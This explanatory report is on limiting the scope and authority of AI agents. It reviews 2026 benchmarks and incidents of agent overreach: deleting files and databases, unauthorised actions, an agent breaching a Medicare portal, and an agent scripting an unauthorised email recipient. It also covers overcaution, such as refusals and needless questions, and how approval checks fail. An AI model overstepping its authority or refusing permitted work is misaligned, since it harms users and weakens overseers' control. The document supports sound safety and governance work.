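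An advisor's objective also affects whether it gains from pressuring clients. Suppose a client has a 20% chance of following plan A, which would be worth 10, and a 90% chance of following plan B, which would be worth 6. An advisor that maximises expected results would recommend B, for an expected value of 5.4 rather than 2. It could do better still by pressuring the client into A, since raising the chance to 70% would raise A's expected value to 7. Drexler proposed scoring each plan on its results *if the client follows it*. The advisor then recommends A and gains nothing from pressure. Drexler warned that competition may favour manipulative advisors anyway, because clients might prefer them.

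Under this approach, one service could map a strawberry, another could design a way to copy it, and a third could run the equipment after people had checked the design. No single service would need to plan the whole job. But something has to coordinate the services, and Drexler acknowledged that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He also saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected advanced services to make dangerous agents easier to build.

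Today's language-model agents fit the proposal only partly. Like a service, they usually work on a user's assignment and then stop, but a single model can write software, send messages and plan. They are therefore limited mostly by the assignment and the access they receive, and much less by a lack of ability.

### The parts of an assignment

The table shows one way to limit each part of an agent's job of booking a venue for a company's conference.

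| Part | In this example | Who sets it | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A booking for 80 people | The user | A person checks the result |
| Permitted effects | Emails to venues and one contract | The user, within company policy | A person approves the contract before the agent signs it |
| Resources | $5,000 and two hours of computing | The company | A payment limit and a computing quota |
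| Time | Finish by Friday | The user | The agent's credentials expire |
| Stopping condition | A signed contract is on file, or the deadline passes | The user and the developer | The program that runs the agent ends the session |
| Authority | Read one calendar, use one email address, pay one invoice | The system's administrator | Access controls outside the model |

The goal usually fails because the user leaves something out. For example, an agent asked to book a hall for 80 people may choose one without wheelchair access because nobody mentioned access.

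A list of permitted effects can fail even if the agent never takes a forbidden action. Each email to a venue is acceptable, but if the agent uses them to provisionally reserve twelve halls, it keeps other customers from booking eleven halls it won't need. Resource limits have a similar gap because they cover only the resources somebody counts. An agent that stays within its $5,000 budget may still take up days of other people's time with questions.

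A deadline limits when the agent acts, but the effects of its actions may last much longer. If the agent signs a contract that renews every year, the company may still be paying long after the agent's credentials have expired. If the stopping condition requires certainty, the agent could keep phoning the venue to confirm the booking. "A signed contract is on file" is a better condition because a simple program can check it, though the check may pass even if the contract has the wrong date.

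Limits on an agent's authority fail when access granted for one purpose can also be used for another. For example, an agent allowed to send email can ask a colleague in finance to raise its payment limit. Security engineers call a related problem the *confused deputy*, in which someone who lacks access tricks a program with legitimate access into using it for them.

The limits can partly make up for each other's failures. For example, the payment limit still holds if the agent misunderstands the goal, and a person who reads the contract may notice the yearly renewal.

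### Which consequences to allow

Permitted effects are the hardest part to specify for an ambitious task. If an AI cures cancer, fewer people will die, and the survivors will eat, travel and vote. An AI that counts all of this as a side effect might offset it by killing as many people as the cure saves.

The designers could exempt all consequences of completing the task from the impact penalty, but this would also exempt harmful ones. For example, an agent told to cure cancer might create an artificial organism that destroys tumours but keeps reproducing and spreads through the biosphere. The exemption would cover this spread because it is a consequence of the cure, just as patients' longer lives are.

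A more careful rule would allow only the consequences that most ways of doing the task have in common. If the task is to cure a disease, a tablet, an operation and an artificial organism might all leave more people alive, but only the organism would spread, so the rule would forbid spreading. This rule seems to need no information about human values, but its results depend on how the designers count the ways of doing the task. If they count each variant separately, there might be a million organisms and only a few effective tablets, and spreading would then be typical. Typical consequences may also be worse than necessary. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should release as little radioactivity as possible, even if most ways of shutting it down would release more.

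The designers could instead list the allowed consequences. For a cancer cure, the list might say that patients may recover, notice their recovery, live longer and use more resources. Lindner and colleagues noted that, except in simple tasks, designers can't assign a reward to every consequence, so the list will be incomplete. An omission only delays the work if the agent has to ask for approval before causing an unlisted consequence, but it can be dangerous if the agent is penalized for that consequence instead. For example, if the list omits higher spending on pensions, the agent has a reason to keep that spending down, which it could do by letting fewer pensioners survive.

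The entries also have to distinguish good versions of a consequence from bad ones. For example, "more people are alive" describes both a successful cure and a hospital that keeps dying patients on machines against their will.

One paper suggested that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources, fill the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that the task could be divided, because biomedical research consists of many different jobs and nobody needs to give all of them to one agent. One system would run experiments in a particular laboratory and another would write up the results. Regulators would decide on trials, and doctors and patients would decide on treatments. AI models that predict what people approve of could point out the parts of a plan that needed attention, and none of these systems would need a definition of human welfare.

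This works fairly well for medicine because regulators and hospitals already have procedures for judging what a treatment may do. These procedures reflect a great deal about human values that the designers don't have to write down again. But simple rules still have exceptions. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can spread from vaccinated children to other people. This helps protect those people, but in rare cases the virus regains its strength and causes paralysis. A ban on treatments that spread would rule the vaccine out, so someone has to weigh the benefit against the harm.

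For many ordinary tasks, people can probably list the allowed consequences without solving the broad problem of human values. This is harder when the task itself changes how people live together. Drexler wrote that the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for self-driving cars and intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. Reforming an institution, one of the uses Christiano had in mind, belongs in the second group.

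### Asking first, and keeping a way back

An agent could fill some of the gaps in a list by asking a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change. Lindner and colleagues mention a method for this by Zhang, Durfee and Singh. The method looks for the most informative questions, so the overseer doesn't have to go through every feature.

An invented example shows how one question can be better than another. A robot can earn 4 points by taking a detour that disturbs nothing, 6 by crossing a clean carpet, or 9 by moving a box out of the way. It can ask one question, and it treats any action it doesn't have permission for as forbidden.

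- If it asks about the carpet and the answer is no, it takes the detour. It loses 5 points if moving the box would have been acceptable.
- If it asks about the box and the answer is no, it also takes the detour. It loses at most 2 points, because the carpet was the only other possibility.

The robot should therefore ask about the box. It never needs to ask about the curtains, because none of its routes affects them.

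Asking the overseer questions helps only if the robot's model includes the features that matter. If the model leaves out a sleeping cat, the robot won't ask about it. A yes-or-no answer may also be too coarse, since permission to change the number of people alive would cover both saving and killing them. And if the robot gets more reward when the overseer says yes, it has an incentive to phrase its questions to get that answer.

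An *abortable plan* lets people stop the work after it has begun. It comes with a second plan for calling off the first, and at every stage the work so far plus the abort plan must have a low total impact. If an AI used self-replicating machines to paint a car pink, for example, it would build a self-destruct signal into each machine, so that people could stop the job with the car half painted and no machines left. In the conference example, the agent could pay a refundable deposit before it committed the whole budget.

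With an abortable plan, people don't have to foresee every bad consequence, as long as they recognise one while the abort plan still works. This is more realistic for some jobs than for others. A trial of a drug that leaves the body within days is easier to call off than a trial of a permanent genetic change, and an agent can't recall an email that someone has already read. The abort plan can also fail, for example if some of the machines mutate and no longer respond to the signal.

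### Enforcement outside the model

A limit in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it, so engineers also enforce limits in the software around the model. Their basic principle is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its job needs. *Task-Based Authorization*, from the documentation of the access-control system OpenFGA, applies this principle to agents. An agent starts with no permissions and gets access to specific actions only when it needs them.

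Ordinary permissions are often too broad for this. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) discusses OAuth, the standard that lets people authorize one application to act for them in another. An OAuth permission can let an agent make transfers, but it can't restrict it to sending $100 to Bob. A newer standard can include such details, but it needs a separate permission for each call, so the user has to confirm every step. In the paper's alternative, a language model translates the task into precise rules once, and an ordinary program then checks every call against them. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and on OpenClaw, a separate agent system, the method allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call. Its weak point is the translation, because the program will enforce a rule even if the model got it wrong.

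In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers wrote the rules themselves. They specified the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model could not add to them. They compared four arrangements:

- A broad credential identifies the task and expires, but does not restrict what the agent does.
- A scoped credential also lists the permitted actions and resources.
- A key-bound credential works only for a program that holds a matching secret key.
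- An external evaluator checks each request, and the system refuses the request if the evaluator's answer is missing or malformed.

The first arrangement shows that a credential can be valid and still set almost no limits. The key-bound credential passed all eight tests, which included a stolen credential, a repeated request and an action outside the task. These tests checked that the software enforced the rules correctly, but not that a system could work out the right rules from a request in ordinary language.

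Enforcement becomes harder when agents pass work to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term *authority drift* for cases where the access that reaches a tool is broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than what the user granted. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes several ways to prevent this. Rules can limit the second agent to a subset of the first agent's permissions, or let it use them only under certain conditions, such as for data from the European Union. They can also limit how many times agents pass authority on. Such rules would stop Armstrong's robot from giving a helper more access than it has, as long as the helper depends on the same access system, but they would not affect a helper that moves freely in the physical world.

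Someone also has to answer for what the agents do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that a chain of delegation must lead back to a human through a record that people can interpret. It also argues that an agent's authority should shrink as the evidence for its decisions gets weaker. Recommending a firewall change, for example, requires less authority than making it. The paper also argues that the agent must not set its own bounds while it is running.

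Checking each action on its own can still miss a pattern. An agent allowed to transfer up to $100 at a time could move $5,000 in fifty transfers. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* therefore recommends checking every action against both the task and everything the agent has done so far. It recommends running these checks in the software that handles tool calls and network traffic, because an attacker can influence any judgement that relies on the text the model reads.

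A task can also change while the agent works on it. If the conference agent finds that every hall is full, it might decide to persuade another customer to cancel. This serves the same goal but is a different job from the one the user approved. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes that an agent should need new outside authorisation whenever its task changes materially. The surrounding system would decide whether to permit the new action, because an agent trying to finish has a reason to regard each workaround as part of the original job. Soto distinguishes this problem from failing to identify the task's scope at the start, and argues that the two need different controls.

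An agent can also lose its task partway through a job. A long job may exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, and the system then clears the conversation or replaces part of it with a summary. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent that lost its context this way. The agent then pursued an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message, though it never ran them. Zava recommends treating a reset as a new session, in which the system reloads the task and its permissions before the agent can use any tool.

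All these external checks depend on a correct description of what the task needs, and they don't assess whether a permitted action is a good idea. If the conference agent may sign one contract, an access check will let it sign a bad one. New authorisation helps only if the person who gives it understands the request, which is less likely if the system asks too often.

### Limiting agency itself

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, proposed a limit inside the model. They regard agency as separate from intelligence, so a very capable system could have little of it. They divide agency into three dimensions:

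- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across different tasks.
- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking people.
- *Goal persistence* is how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's internal activity, would measure each dimension. The activity at one layer of the model is a long list of numbers, h, and the probe identifies a direction v in which these numbers shift as, say, persistence increases. To change the model's behaviour, the system would replace h with h + αv, where α controls the size and sign of the change. A change of 1 in α moves the probe's reading by one standard deviation on a set of test cases. An operator would choose a target between −1 and 1, and the system would adjust α until a second probe's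 reading matched the target.

Operators could then set different levels for different jobs. Boddy and Joseph suggested low rigidity and low independence for an agent in critical infrastructure, with high persistence to make it reliable. Regulators could require tests before agents are released and cap their agency. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

The idea is attractive because it does not rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. But Boddy and Joseph had not tested it, and acknowledged that it needed validation. The work they built on adjusted a chatbot's representation of its user, such as the user's age or education, whereas persistence appears over many steps and may not correspond to a single direction in the model's activity. The suggested setting for infrastructure also seems risky, because a persistent agent is more likely to look for a way around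 a restriction. Low agency does not prevent every harm either, since an agent with no persistence or independence could still delete the wrong files if someone gave it a careless instruction.

### Developers' rules for their models

The leading developers also limit scope in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for an agreed scope when a model works with some autonomy, covering which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The scope must also include a time or a checkable condition at which the work ends unless someone renews it. Under the Model Spec, models should also not adopt further goals of their own, such as gaining power or preserving themselves.

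Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised, as a conscientious professional would. It asks for particular caution before destructive actions, because the moment just before one is usually the best time to wait for human confirmation. Because waiting can slow long tasks, it also encourages Claude to look for ways to ask a question, or to keep its choices clear and reversible, while it continues working.

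These rules address much the same issues as the table for the conference agent, and they can also apply to situations that no administrator foresaw. A model that has learned them might ask before reserving twelve halls, even though its email access allows it to reserve them. But the developers rely mainly on training to make the models follow the rules, and a model that sincerely tries to follow them can still misjudge what its user would accept. In that case, the payment limit and the expiry date on its credentials still apply.

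## How often current agents exceed their task

An agent *overreaches* when it acts outside its task scope or authority while pursuing a legitimate task. In 2026 several research groups measured how often language-model agents overreach when their users ask for nothing harmful. They found overreach in 0.2% to 61% of runs, and much of that spread comes from the design of the tests.

### What the studies tested

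*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested eleven models on office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted any other change as a violation, except marking a handled email as read. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint about a software timeout. Four models sent the reply but also added an unrequested comment to a linked internal ticket. The violation rate was 8.4% for clear requests and 38.8% for ambiguous ones, such as a request to forward Alice's email when two emails fit the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, and any change they made before asking counted as a violation.

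*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions into 286 tasks across ten areas of work and private life. For each task, the researchers listed the actions that would exceed the user's authorisation. For example, an agent may read a forum to diagnose a programming error but may not post there under the user's name. The agents could always take the forbidden action, but they could also finish the task without it, and a simulated user answered their questions. The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The best of the 24 combinations exceeded the user's authorisation in 10.5% of runs and the worst in 26.6%.

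*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 648 tasks designed to elicit unauthorised actions. Each task has several unauthorised shortcuts, usually six, and a permitted route that takes some effort. The output of a permitted step contains a detail that makes an unauthorised next step seem natural. In the paper's main example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has all the contact details it needs, but also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

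Coding agents can do more direct damage, because they run commands on the user's computer. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on 500 scenarios, with about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asked for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files, and one agent deleted all five, including the only copy of the credentials for a live database.

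*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in working imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. Of its 44 tasks, 24 test safety, and a run on one of these gets a negative score if the agent takes a harmful action. When asked to clean up an inbox once, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters. Some safety tasks contain malicious instructions hidden in documents or emails, so the unsafe runs include successful attacks as well as overreach.

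| Study | Setting | What counts as a violation | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Office work | Any change outside a list of authorised ones | 15.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten areas of work and private life | Any action on a list of unauthorised ones | 19.2% |
| Cao and colleagues | Seven areas, with planted shortcuts | Any tool call on a list of shortcuts | 3% to 61%, by model |
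| Qu and colleagues | Coding | An unauthorised change, or an unauthorised look at sensitive files | 0.2% to 27.7%, by model and product |
| Li and colleagues | Office work | A harmful action in a safety task | 7% to 33%, by model and harness |

### Why the rates are not comparable

Some researchers selected tasks on which agents were likely to overreach. Cao and colleagues' automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. They revised the tasks that failed the check, and people reviewed those that still failed after three rounds. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overreach in ordinary use. If agents took such a shortcut half the time it was available, but only one ordinary job in fifty offered one, they would overreach in about 1% of ordinary jobs. *ScopeBench* (2026) has an even harsher design, in which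 an agent can complete the task only by breaking the stated limits, so every completed task is a violation.

The overall violation rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, ambiguous requests made up 22% of the runs but 57% of the runs with a violation. If half the requests had been ambiguous, the same models would have had an overall violation rate of about 24% instead of 15.2%.

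The tests also count different things. Searching a manager's mailbox is a typical violation in Cao and colleagues' benchmark, but the office benchmark would not record it because it counts only changes, not reading. A list of forbidden actions has the opposite weakness to a list of permitted ones, since it misses any overreach the researchers did not foresee. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their figure leaves out such actions.

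How often agents exceed their task, and which agents do so most, can depend on whether the rate is calculated over all runs or only those in which the agent acted. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 instructions, many of them deliberately vague, for work such as deleting old branches or restarting services. Among runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% involved the wrong target or too broad an action. Agents often stopped or asked a question instead, so the share of all runs was between 27.0% and 46.3%. An agent based on DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate across all runs but one of the lowest across runs in which it acted, because it acted far more often than the others.

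People also disagree about what a request authorises. Three annotators judged 106 possible changes from the office benchmark without seeing its verdicts. They had no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority matched the benchmark's verdict in 72 cases. If only changes visible to outsiders count, the benchmark's overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

### Capability and overreach

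In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, models that completed more tasks also overreached more often, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 models. Llama 4 Maverick completed 27% of its runs and overreached in 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% and overreached in 57%. Five Qwen models completed 90% to 93% and overreached in 43% to 61%.

This is partly because an agent that gets little done has few chances to exceed its task. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared agents with and without guidance on using the simulated services. Without guidance, the six models in the OpenClaw harness succeeded in at most 8% of runs on ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in at most 4% of runs on safety tasks. With guidance, success rose to between 39% and 63%, and unsafe actions to between 7% and 23%.

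Among models that can do the work, overreach has little relation to ability. The largest Qwen model had the lowest rate of overreach in its family, and a model less than a tenth of its size had the highest. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completion and overreach across their 24 combinations. In the office benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Greater ability gives a model more opportunities to overreach, but models of similar ability evidently differ widely in how often they do so.

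The tasks seldom required overreach. Cao and colleagues examined up to 32 runs by eight models on each of 644 tasks. At least one run succeeded without any listed violation on 555 tasks, which is 86% of the total and 94% of the 590 that any run completed. On the other 35 completed tasks, every successful run involved a violation. This doesn't mean that every model could succeed without one, since on the average task only about a third of runs were both successful and free of violations. But the unauthorised action, like the broken vase, was usually a convenience on the way to a goal that the agent could have reached without it.

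The size of the possible damage made little difference to how agents behaved. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted in 65.5% of runs when an instruction affected a small, contained system and in 64.0% when an otherwise similar instruction affected a shared or live one. Most of the models they tested were small and are no longer current, but Zhang and colleagues found something similar with newer models. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when the action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. In both comparisons, a low-impact agent should act clearly less often when the possible damage is greater.

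### Clearer instructions

Stating the limits of the task had the largest measured effect. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding products 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They then repeated the tasks with one added statement of whose files, which environment and which component the agent could change.

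| Product | Tasks with out-of-scope changes, before | After | Tasks with the correct result, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 128 | 0 | 25% | 94% |
| Codex | 54 of 128 | 0 | 34% | 99% |
| Qwen Code | 24 of 128 | 0 | 21% | 49% |

Stating the limits helped the agents finish more tasks in this experiment, because the original requests had left out information they needed. Of the 143 recorded out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. It seems harsh to blame an agent for breaking a rule it had not been given, although it could have asked. The experiment shows the best case, because the researchers took the stated limits from the answer key. A real user may forget a limit or not know that one is needed.

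Qu and colleagues took 76 scenarios and removed a paragraph that told Claude Code what the user had consented to. The rate of overreach rose from 0% to 17.1% with one model, from 3.9% to 21.1% with another and from 3.9% to 15.8% with a third. When they also varied several other features of the scenarios, the effect on the first model shrank to 2.6 percentage points, so the benefit of including the paragraph depends heavily on the task.

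General rules of conduct were less reliable. Li and colleagues wrote ten, including one to ignore instructions embedded in documents. Adding them to the tool guidance reduced Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate of unsafe actions from 48% to 33% in one harness, but in OpenClaw the rate was 23% with the rules and 18% without them. The rule about embedded instructions led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to ignore a legal notice that prohibited changes to some contracts until clients had been told. It classified the notice as an embedded instruction and changed all five contracts.

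### Asking first

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two additions to the prompt on 115 of its harder tasks. One told the agent to ask before any change that outsiders would see or that affected something the user had not named. The other told it to list its intended changes before making them.

| Model | Violations: usual prompt | Ask first | List first | Tasks finished: usual prompt | Ask first | List first |
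|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 20.0% | 93.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% | 95.7% |

Asking first reduced violations by half or more, but it also lowered the share of tasks finished by 13 to 17 percentage points. Listing the changes lowered completion less, but its effect on violations was statistically clear only for Qwen.

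The overall completion rate understates how much asking reduces task completion. The 45 ambiguous tasks in this test have no goal, so the benchmark counts them as finished whatever the agent does, and the entire drop comes from the other 70. On those, GPT-5.4's completion rate fell from about 93% to about 66%. However, the benchmark has no user to answer the agent's questions. In practice, many of the unfinished tasks would only be delayed until someone replied.

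Other studies found no such drawback, though their evidence is weaker. OpenHands, the one product in Qu and colleagues' study that asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products with the same models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% compared with 70% to 74% for the others. However, the products differ in other ways too, and the OpenHands overreach figures exclude runs that timed out. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, and agents may be more likely to ask when a limit is easy to notice.

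A low rate of overreach can also come from needless caution. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions in OpenClaw, 7%, partly because it refused to work in 39 runs across 21 tasks. It refused because it received a message from the simulated services that authentication was disabled. In another harness, it received the same message and continued working. In the office benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes but asked unnecessary questions most often, in 17.3% of runs on clear requests.

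### More planning and narrower permissions

Cao and colleagues tested a harness that separates planning from execution. For one Qwen model, it cut the share of runs with overreach from 61% to 8%. But the share of runs that succeeded without overreach also fell, from 37% to about 21%, because the agent completed much less of its work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, extra reasoning made no overall difference to overreach, which occurred in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

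The evidence on narrower permissions is mixed. OpenClaw lets agents run only six shell commands by default. Flash-Lite's rate of unsafe behavior was 23% in OpenClaw and 33% in Google's own harness. But when Li and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Claude Code and Codex, the difference was at most three percentage points. One likely reason is that an agent needs access to email and files for its ordinary work, and a short list of allowed commands can't separate wanted emails from unwanted ones. Permissions that depend on the task, the form of least privilege that the access-control researchers recommend, could make that distinction.

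Some coding products use a second model to approve or block each action. Given the original requests, the checkers in Yang and colleagues' study approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. When the researchers resubmitted the same actions with the limits stated, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% and blocked fewer legitimate actions. Replacing a checker with a stronger model did not reliably help.

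Codex's checker rates both how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one test with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation called the effect small, limited or reversible. The checker in effect let low impact make up for a lack of authority, so a system that needs to limit both impact and authority has to enforce the two limits separately.

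### Three incidents outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait appears to have been lost when the system condensed the conversation to fit the model's memory. The agent began deleting emails. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer.

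Yue's instructions were clear, unlike the ambiguous requests that cause many of the violations in the benchmarks. But the agent had more authority than it needed. To suggest deletions, it needed permission to read email but not to delete it, and without permission to delete, it could have forgotten the instruction harmlessly. Yue also lacked a stop control that worked from her phone. The benchmarks would probably miss this kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues' tasks, for example, last at most five minutes, which gives an agent little time to forget its instructions.

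A second incident in 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Ji and colleagues describe how a coding agent, reportedly working in a test environment, deleted the company's live database and its backups. They attribute this to an instruction that did not confine the agent to the test environment. A clearer instruction might have helped, but credentials that worked only in the test environment would have protected the database even if the agent had misunderstood its instructions.

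The third incident affected people who had never given the agent a task. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September ("Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", Information Age, November 2026). Whatever its task was, the agent again lacked a limit on its authority, in this case a barrier outside the model to keep it out of systems its operator had no permission to enter. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so an impact penalty might not have prevented the breach.

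## Choosing between narrow and broad delegation

An agent that sometimes exceeds its task can still be worth using if its mistakes do little harm. Whoever deploys it has to decide how much discretion to give it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares AI agents with human ones, such as lawyers and company directors, and finds that delegating more increases both the gains and the risks.

### The price of a small chance

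Suppose a company can give an agent a narrow or a broad version of the same task. On average, broad delegation pays only if

b > Δp · L

where b is the extra benefit per task, Δp is the added chance of a disaster per task, and L is the loss if the disaster happens. If broad delegation earns an extra $1,000 per task and the disaster is a long blackout that costs $10 billion, the added chance has to be below 1,000/10,000,000,000, or one in ten million. The agents in the overreach studies exceeded their tasks in 0.2% to 61% of runs. Very few of those actions could have caused a disaster, but the rates are a long way from one in ten million.

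The company could try to show by testing that the chance is low enough. If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance has to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/p trials. For a failure rate of one in ten million, that means 30 million trials without a failure. If each trial took an hour, a thousand copies of the agent running continuously would need almost three and a half years.

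An agent that was only just safe enough, with a true failure rate of one in ten million, would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 30 million trials, and so of failing this test. The trials also have to resemble real use. The company couldn't risk causing real blackouts, so it would have to use a simulation, and the agent might behave differently if it could tell it was in one.

The test becomes much easier if something limits the loss. The table keeps the extra benefit at $1,000 per task.

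| Largest possible loss | Highest acceptable added chance | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

A company can often work out the largest loss an agent could cause by looking at its own systems. If the agent can spend at most $10,000 and can't touch anything else of value, the company doesn't need a precise estimate of how often it goes wrong. This is a strong reason to limit the possible loss before estimating probabilities.

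The limit can fail too, but the company can test it separately. Suppose the agent attempts a disastrous action in at most one task in 1,000, and a barrier outside the model lets through at most one attempt in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives at most one disaster in ten million tasks, and testing them takes about 3,000 trials for the agent and 30,000 for the barrier. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, which they are not if the agent looks for gaps in the barrier and makes its attempts there.

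The inequality also compares only averages, so by its standard a certain gain of $10 billion spread over ten million tasks would offset a 63% chance of at least one $10 billion disaster. A company might reasonably refuse that bet, and no later profit could make up for human extinction.

It also ignores who bears the loss. A company worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so for the company the acceptable chance is one in 50,000, 200 times too high for everyone else. Liability rules, which Kolt recommends, can make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, but only up to what it and its insurers can afford.

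Narrow delegation also has risks. If tired human operators cause a blackout once in a million shifts and an agent with wide discretion would do so once in two million, Δp is negative and broad delegation is better however large the loss.

### What approvals cost and what they catch

The most common way to keep delegation narrow is to make the agent ask permission, which takes time. A person who answers 100 requests a day, at half a minute each, spends 50 minutes on them, and an agent that stops to ask at midnight may do nothing until morning. Kolt points out that frequent requests for clarification can defeat the purpose of delegating.

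People also stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or edit a file. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that people aren't reading them. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

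In *auto mode*, a separate classifier checks each action in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. Together, they would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, so adding a person to approve each step would have improved on the classifier by just over half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Still, the gap in the experiment is too large for unmotivated testers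 alone to explain.

The classifier blocks dangerous commands much more reliably than a bored person, but it still missed 11% of them. If an agent attempts such a command in one task in 1,000, one will get past the classifier about every 9,000 tasks. At $1,000 of extra benefit per task, this would justify a possible loss of up to about $9 million, far less than $10 billion. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

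Further evidence suggests that reviewers grow less attentive. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, in which approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points with longer use and written comments fell by 22%. It also describes a 1999 flight simulation in which people who relied on an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, compared with 3% for people without an aid. A better classifier could therefore make the remaining human review worse, because people would have even less reason to expect an error.

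Human review seems more useful when reviewers make fewer decisions and each one matters more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections may reflect taste, but they suggest that people read the plans.

### How much freedom users already give

Many users choose broad delegation. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without a request. In August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company already used auto mode.

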